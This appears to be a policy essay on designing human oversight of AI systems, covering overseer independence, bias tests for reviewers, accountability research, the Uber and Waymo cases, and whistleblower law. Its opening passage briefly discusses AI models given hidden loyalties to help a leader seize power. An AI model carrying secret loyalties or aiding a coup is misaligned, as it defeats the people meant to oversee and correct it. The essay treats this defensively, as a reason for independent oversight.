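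Human overseers matter more in this scenario because they are among the few people left who could refuse. They can test a model for hidden loyalties, notice an illegal order in its logs, and report what they find to a court or legislature. If the leader has chosen them for their loyalty to him, he has removed this check too.

Numbers can help here only if the overseers are independent of him. Suppose ten people could each see evidence of a plot, and each would report it with a probability of 30%, regardless of what the others did. The chance that at least one reports it is then 97%. If the leader replaced them with ten loyalists who would each report it with a probability of 2%, the chance would fall to 18%, although the organisational chart would look the same. (These probabilities are invented.)

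The argument depends on a forecast that AI will be able to replace most of the people a coup requires, including those who use force. Leaders who want loyal staff usually have ordinary reasons, such as getting their policies carried out, and nothing in the announcement of the Super Intelligence Force suggests a plot. Courts, legislatures and state governments would also remain in place. A hostile overseer is dangerous too, because someone with deep access to a model could make it loyal to herself.

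Still, the precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they are meant to prevent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and share the most dangerous capabilities with more than one group. It follows that whoever commands a powerful system shouldn't be the only one who can appoint or dismiss the people checking it. A legislature could appoint some of them, and a court or an inspector general could receive their reports directly.

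### Examinations and protected jobs

The Brazilian and British results suggest that competitive examinations and independent appointment boards are the natural remedies for patronage. An examination in AI evaluation would keep out clearly unqualified candidates and protect competent government supporters from the suspicion that they got the job through friends.

Hiring overseers by exam does nothing about their own political opinions, because a person can score full marks and still judge her party leniently. A leader can also get around the exam by appointing people to temporary or exempt posts. The exam requirement therefore has to cover those posts, or at least limit how long they last.

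Protected tenure deals with the fear of dismissal. In Lewis's data, programmes whose managers served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between appointees and career staff. But only 7% of the programmes had such managers, and those programmes may have differed in other ways. The British governors also served fixed terms but still did worse when they had a friend in the ministry. An ambitious person in a secure job can still want a better one, so whoever decides on promotions also has to be independent.

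Tenure has the drawback that Spenkuch and colleagues measured, because it keeps people in place under leaders they disagree with. That drawback seems acceptable for an official who decides whether a model passes a safety test, since a politically convenient pass might cause harm. Tenure is harder to justify for the official who writes the government's AI strategy, whose job is to carry out the voters' choice.

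### Mixed panels and Community Notes

An employer that can't find reviewers without political opinions can combine reviewers whose opinions differ. In the example at the start, an error that helps one party is caught 63% of the time by a supporter of that party and 91% of the time by a supporter of its rival. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, a panel with one of each catches 97% of such errors when either member can block an output, and 58% when both must agree to block it. The panel is even-handed under either rule because its catch rate is the same whichever party the error helps.

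Two supporters of the same party would catch 87% of the errors that helped their side and 99% of those that helped the rival. Adding more supporters of that party makes the panel more accurate but doesn't remove its bias towards that party.

Members of real panels also discuss their cases, which may moderate their views. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) found that in many areas of law, US judges voted less along party lines when a colleague on the panel came from the other party. But judges have to give reasons in public, and two reviewers who decide in seconds may have little influence on each other.

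X, formerly Twitter, applies a rule of agreement on a very large scale. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A simple majority isn't enough to publish a note. The core of the published algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater generally is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm works out from past ratings without asking anyone's party. If only one side likes a note, the product fᵤ × fₙ accounts for most of its good ratings and iₙ stays low. If people from both ends of the scale like it, iₙ rises. A note generally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear to everyone.

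The notes that are published seem to be good. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and rated 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimate that a note cut later reposts by 46%. Notes usually arrive after a post has spread, so they reduced reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%.

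Most notes never pass. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group and a critic of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. For 209 of those posts (74%), X wasn't showing the note to all users. The group chose the posts, so that share may not be typical, but a rule that requires both sides to agree will do worst on the most divisive subjects. One side can also block an accurate note by rating it unhelpful.

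A deployer should therefore use such a rule only where a wrong flag does more harm than a missed error. Labelling a politician's statement as false is a reasonable example. But it would be much safer to let any one overseer pause a dangerous AI system, and to require agreement across viewpoints before the system restarts.

### Testing for a double standard

An employer can measure a reviewer's double standard by giving her the same case twice with the party names swapped. For example, she might review an AI summary containing the claim that a Democratic senator misled the public about a budget, and later the same summary with a Republican senator instead. She should reach the same decision on both.

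Suppose she reviews 200 such pairs, with the two versions weeks apart and mixed into other work. In 40 pairs, she flags only the version that criticises party A, and in 16 she flags only the version that criticises party B. In the other 144, she either flags both or flags neither. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired decisions, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed:

(40 − 16)² / (40 + 16) = 576 / 56 ≈ 10.3

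If party made no difference, the 56 changes should split roughly evenly, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 10.3 or more would occur by chance in about one test in 700. She flags criticism of party A 12 percentage points more often (24 out of 200), with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19 points.

With only 50 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 10 to 4 and the statistic 2.6, so the employer couldn't tell a double standard from chance. An employer that tests 20 fair reviewers should expect about one to exceed 3.84 by chance, so it should retest anyone who does before drawing conclusions. It shouldn't just pool the whole team's answers, because opposing biases among supporters of the two parties could cancel out.

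Swapping the names in a case can make a true statement false, for example if only one party voted for a tax cut. Someone who knows the subject has to check that both versions are equally plausible, and invented politicians may work better than real ones. A reviewer who recognises the second version will probably repeat her first answer, which would hide her bias.

The test doesn't show which of her two thresholds is right, or why they differ. She may dislike party B, fear a manager who supports party A, or be following slanted guidelines. To investigate, the employer can give the same pairs to reviewers who have a different manager or different guidelines. Where the decision doesn't depend on the party, the employer can also hide the names from everyone.

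## Holding overseers to account

An employer that finds a double standard in a reviewer's decisions will probably first ask her to explain them. Accountability is the duty to explain one's judgements to someone who can impose consequences. It can make an overseer check more carefully, but it can also make her defensive or eager to please, depending on what she has to answer for and to whom.

### Answering for results or for the way of working

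*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes two pure types of accountability. Under outcome accountability, a radiologist who checks an AI tool answers for whether her patients came to harm. Under process accountability, she answers for how she reached her decision, for example whether she compared the tool's output with the images and earlier scans. Most employers use a mixture of the two.

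Judging overseers by outcomes rewards luck. Suppose each reviewer at a hospital encounters ten dangerous errors a year, and one in ten missed errors causes visible harm. A good reviewer who catches 80% of errors has an 82% chance of a year without visible harm, and a poor one who catches half has a 60% chance. If the hospital has equal numbers of each and disciplines everyone whose misses caused visible harm, almost a third of the people it disciplines will be good reviewers, and most of the poor reviewers will go undisciplined.

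Blame also changes how readily a reviewer objects. If F is what a mistaken override costs her personally and M is what a missed error costs her, her own interest is to object when

p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability, in her view, that the output is wrong. Suppose a missed bleed does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary second look. If she bore the costs in that proportion, she would object whenever p was above 5%. But managers see all her mistaken overrides, and they may trace only one missed error in ten back to her. M then falls from 19 to 1.9, and her threshold rises to about 34%. She would sign off an output that she thought had a 30% chance of being wrong. (These figures are invented.)

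Defenders of outcome accountability reply that process accountability can turn into ritual, with employees following the accepted steps and using them to excuse bad results. This is a danger in oversight because a reviewer can open every scan and complete every form but notice nothing. Planted tests help with this problem because they measure results regardless of which missed errors happen to hurt someone. An employer can judge a reviewer by those results and ask about her process when investigating a particular case.

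### Experiments with automated aids

In a study Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid wasn't. Taking the aid away would still have been a poor remedy, because students with it responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84).

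In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy, using the same kind of simulated flight. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and obeyed fewer wrong instructions. Those held accountable for something else, such as their response time, showed no such benefit. The practical rule is to hold overseers accountable for accuracy. For example, a contractor who has to explain slow work should also have to explain wrong ratings.

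The effect was weaker among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an earlier report on students and pilots, describes the same pattern. Feeling responsible may make people more careful, or it may just be more common among careful people. Most pilots already know they are accountable for the aircraft, so a reminder from an experimenter probably adds little.

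Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether the effect carries over to other tasks. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in simulated combat. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable.

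*Check the box!* (2023) comes closer to current AI oversight. Its 93 participants, mostly students, played hiring managers who twice chose five of ten applicants with help from what they believed was an AI dashboard. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages. Before they began, a third read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Another third read that similar systems made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The rest received only basic instructions.

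People who received the message about responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. People who had read about errors did check more. They also rated their own decisions more highly. That doesn't prove they chose better applicants, but across the experiment, participants who checked more tended to choose better ones.

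With about 30 people per instruction, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from telling people they were responsible. The warning about errors also gave people instructions, while the responsibility message mostly described the law. An employer that wants reviewers to check more should therefore tell them how the system fails and which information would expose the failure, not just have them sign a statement that they are responsible.

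More direct evidence on AI advice may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a preregistered experiment in which people forecast product demand with or without an AI tool. The researchers vary how accountable participants are for the AI's errors. The experiment began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027.

Accountability can also lead people to interfere too much. Patil and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people rewarded for accuracy were less likely to follow a decision rule they were given. The rule was a good one and people did worse when they abandoned it, though Patil and colleagues present this as a search for something better. An overseer whose AI system is right 99% of the time is in a similar position. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that people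 who work with systems far more capable than themselves may intervene more than they should. Employers therefore have to hold overseers accountable for false alarms as well as misses, in proportion to the harm each does.

### Who asks for the explanation

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on when accountability improves thinking. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and the way the decision was made rather than about a particular answer.

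When people know what the questioner thinks, it is easiest for them to agree. They also tend to defend a decision if they learn only after making it that they must explain it. A manager who announces that the AI tool is excellent and then asks why a reviewer overrode it risks both reactions.

These conditions are demanding. Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that only carefully designed forms of accountability make people more self-critical, and that most forms don't improve judgement. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* also gives reason to be wary of the more encouraging laboratory results. Most experiments on process accountability deliberately kept participants from knowing which methods their questioner approved of. But in a company, reviewers usually know the approved method, so process accountability may teach them to follow it even if it is defective.

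The tone of the request also matters. In many of the experiments, people accountable for their process expected an interview, while those accountable for outcomes sometimes only received a bonus for good results. The interview may have made people feel respected, which could explain part of the benefit. According to Patil and colleagues, changing a few words can turn an interrogation ("justify/defend your views") into a friendly enquiry ("help us to understand why you see things as you do").

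*Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable didn't always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to conform by stressing what was acceptable to the people they answered to. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguish between accountability that changes how intelligence analysts think and accountability that changes only what they say they think. If accountability leads an AI overseer who privately doubts a model to write what her director wants to read, it has made her less useful.

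An employer can follow most of Lerner and Tetlock's advice cheaply. At the start of a shift, it can tell reviewers that someone will ask them about a few of their cases. It can then choose those cases at random from both approvals and overrides. The person who asks should be a knowledgeable colleague from another team who hasn't given an opinion of the tool. Changing that colleague every month will make it harder for reviewers to learn whom to please.

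### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can also protect the wrong party. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the overseer absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites Elish in warning organisations not to add a human just to deflect responsibility.

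Gaube and colleagues' framework contains a useful test of whether it is fair to blame an overseer. To intervene, an overseer must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

#### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian and sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Until then, Vasquez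 could notice the danger only by watching the road, and she was looking down for most of that time.

The driver could brake or steer at any time, so she did have control. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from relying on a machine. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely looked at the cabin recordings that could have shown drivers not watching the road.

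In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's argument only partly fits this case. Vasquez had the means to prevent the death and neglected the one task she was there for, so it was reasonable to hold her accountable. But Uber had put one person alone in a car to watch for rare failures, although psychologists had known since the 1940s that people do this badly. The criminal case punished her for her lapse of attention but did not address the decisions that had made such a lapse likely.

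#### The remote assistant and the school bus

In another case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The assistant had much less control, because the software was driving and, according to Waymo, can reject an assistant's suggestions.

It is less clear what the assistant knew. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks about the assistant's driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe guidance. If the screen showed the bus as it had been a few seconds earlier, the assistant might have accurately described what was on the screen. Waymo decides whom to hire, which connection to use and when its software should reject advice, so the answers to the office's questions could shift much of the responsibility to the company.

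The senator's report mentions no punishment. Waymo's usual response to a mistake, suspending the assistant's certificate until she has retrained, is proportionate if she misread a clear picture. If the picture was old or the question on the screen was ambiguous, retraining her would not stop the next assistant from making the same mistake. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame, so it is more likely to find such causes than a manager who only has to decide whether to discipline someone.

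#### Whether observers blame the overseer

Research on how people assign blame gives mixed support to Elish. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* concludes that outside observers, such as managers, may give users too much credit for what happens and blame them for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. But *The Algorithm Let Them Do It* asked people about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, and advice from another person had about the same effect.

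Both findings could be right. A judge who follows biased advice can blame the software, while a safety driver who fails to brake is the most visible person at the scene. So an organisation has to stop managers from blaming reviewers for the system's failures, and also stop reviewers from blaming the system for approvals they gave without thinking.

### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, assumes that some overseers will be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies make the same assumption about politicians, so they have elections, courts and a division of powers. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" and derives principles for AI oversight from it, including limited mandates, collective decisions, transparency and review by courts or other bodies.

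A limited mandate restricts what an overseer may decide and for how long. An official who approves AI tools for a hospital group might serve for three years and have no power to change the approval criteria. If she is careless, the group can replace her at the end of her term without proving misconduct. Collective decisions make it harder for one careless or corrupt person to determine the result, although colleagues who share a blind spot will still miss the same errors. Transparency lets people outside the team see the criteria, the reasons and how often overseers intervene. Review gives someone with no stake in the original decision the power to overturn it.

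Laux also distinguishes between a human who is part of the decision, as when a scan report has no effect until the radiologist signs it, and one who can correct an AI's decision that otherwise stands. The difference affects what an overseer can fairly answer for. A radiologist can explain each report she signed, but someone who watches thousands of automatic decisions can explain how she chose which ones to examine, not every one she let through.

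Laux drew these principles from democratic theory rather than from trials of AI oversight, so nobody knows how many errors they would prevent. Overseers may also resent them, since Patil and colleagues point out that people react badly to controls that portray them as lazy or incompetent. An employer can reduce this resentment by applying the same rules to senior staff and by telling overseers, truthfully, that a record of their reasons will protect them if something goes wrong.

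### A checklist for an oversight post

Anyone who creates an oversight post, or is thinking of taking one, can ask five questions.

1. Does a document give her the authority to stop the system? The AI Act will require deployers to give overseers of high-risk systems "authority", but a job description should say which systems she may stop, for how long, and who may restart them. It is worth asking when someone last used this power and what happened to that person.
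2. Does she have time to use it? Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that override rights have to work in practice and that scrutiny has to be realistic under time pressure. If a proper check takes three minutes and the schedule allows one, the employer is responsible for the checks she skips.
3. Does she record her reasons at the time? A sentence written before anyone knows the outcome is better evidence than an explanation after an accident. If only overrides need a written reason, approving becomes the easier choice, so she should also have to explain a random sample of her approvals.
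4. Where can she appeal? If a manager overrules her or disciplines her for an override, someone outside that manager's chain of command should hear the case within a fixed time. The system should stay in a safe state in the meantime if people don't urgently need it. People whom the decision affects need a route of appeal too, because they may know facts that she never saw.
5. What protects her from retaliation? An internal policy helps only as long as the employer follows it, so she also needs to know whether the law covers her.

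### Whistleblower protection

The law protects some overseers much better than others. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected certain employees of companies that develop the most powerful models. They may report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

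SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes radiologists and contract raters who work for staffing firms. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who reports that a model gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time may therefore get no protection from this part of the law. The safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 would have to show, among other things, that they had made a protected report.

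Most other American workers depend on general whistleblower laws, which typically protect people who report illegal conduct. These laws leave a serious gap because much unsafe use of AI isn't illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people nationwide, including contractors, who report AI dangers and security weaknesses.

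The EU's protection covers more people. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive protects employees, the self-employed, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. But the duties on high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 or later. Until then, a reviewer who reports that her employer gives her no time to check a hiring tool may not be reporting a breach of the Act.

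A deployer can close some of these gaps by contract. It can require its vendors to let reviewers report safety problems directly to the deployer, to keep paying those who do during the investigation, and to get the deployer's agreement before dismissing them. A remote assistant in Manila would then have some protection even if neither law covered her.
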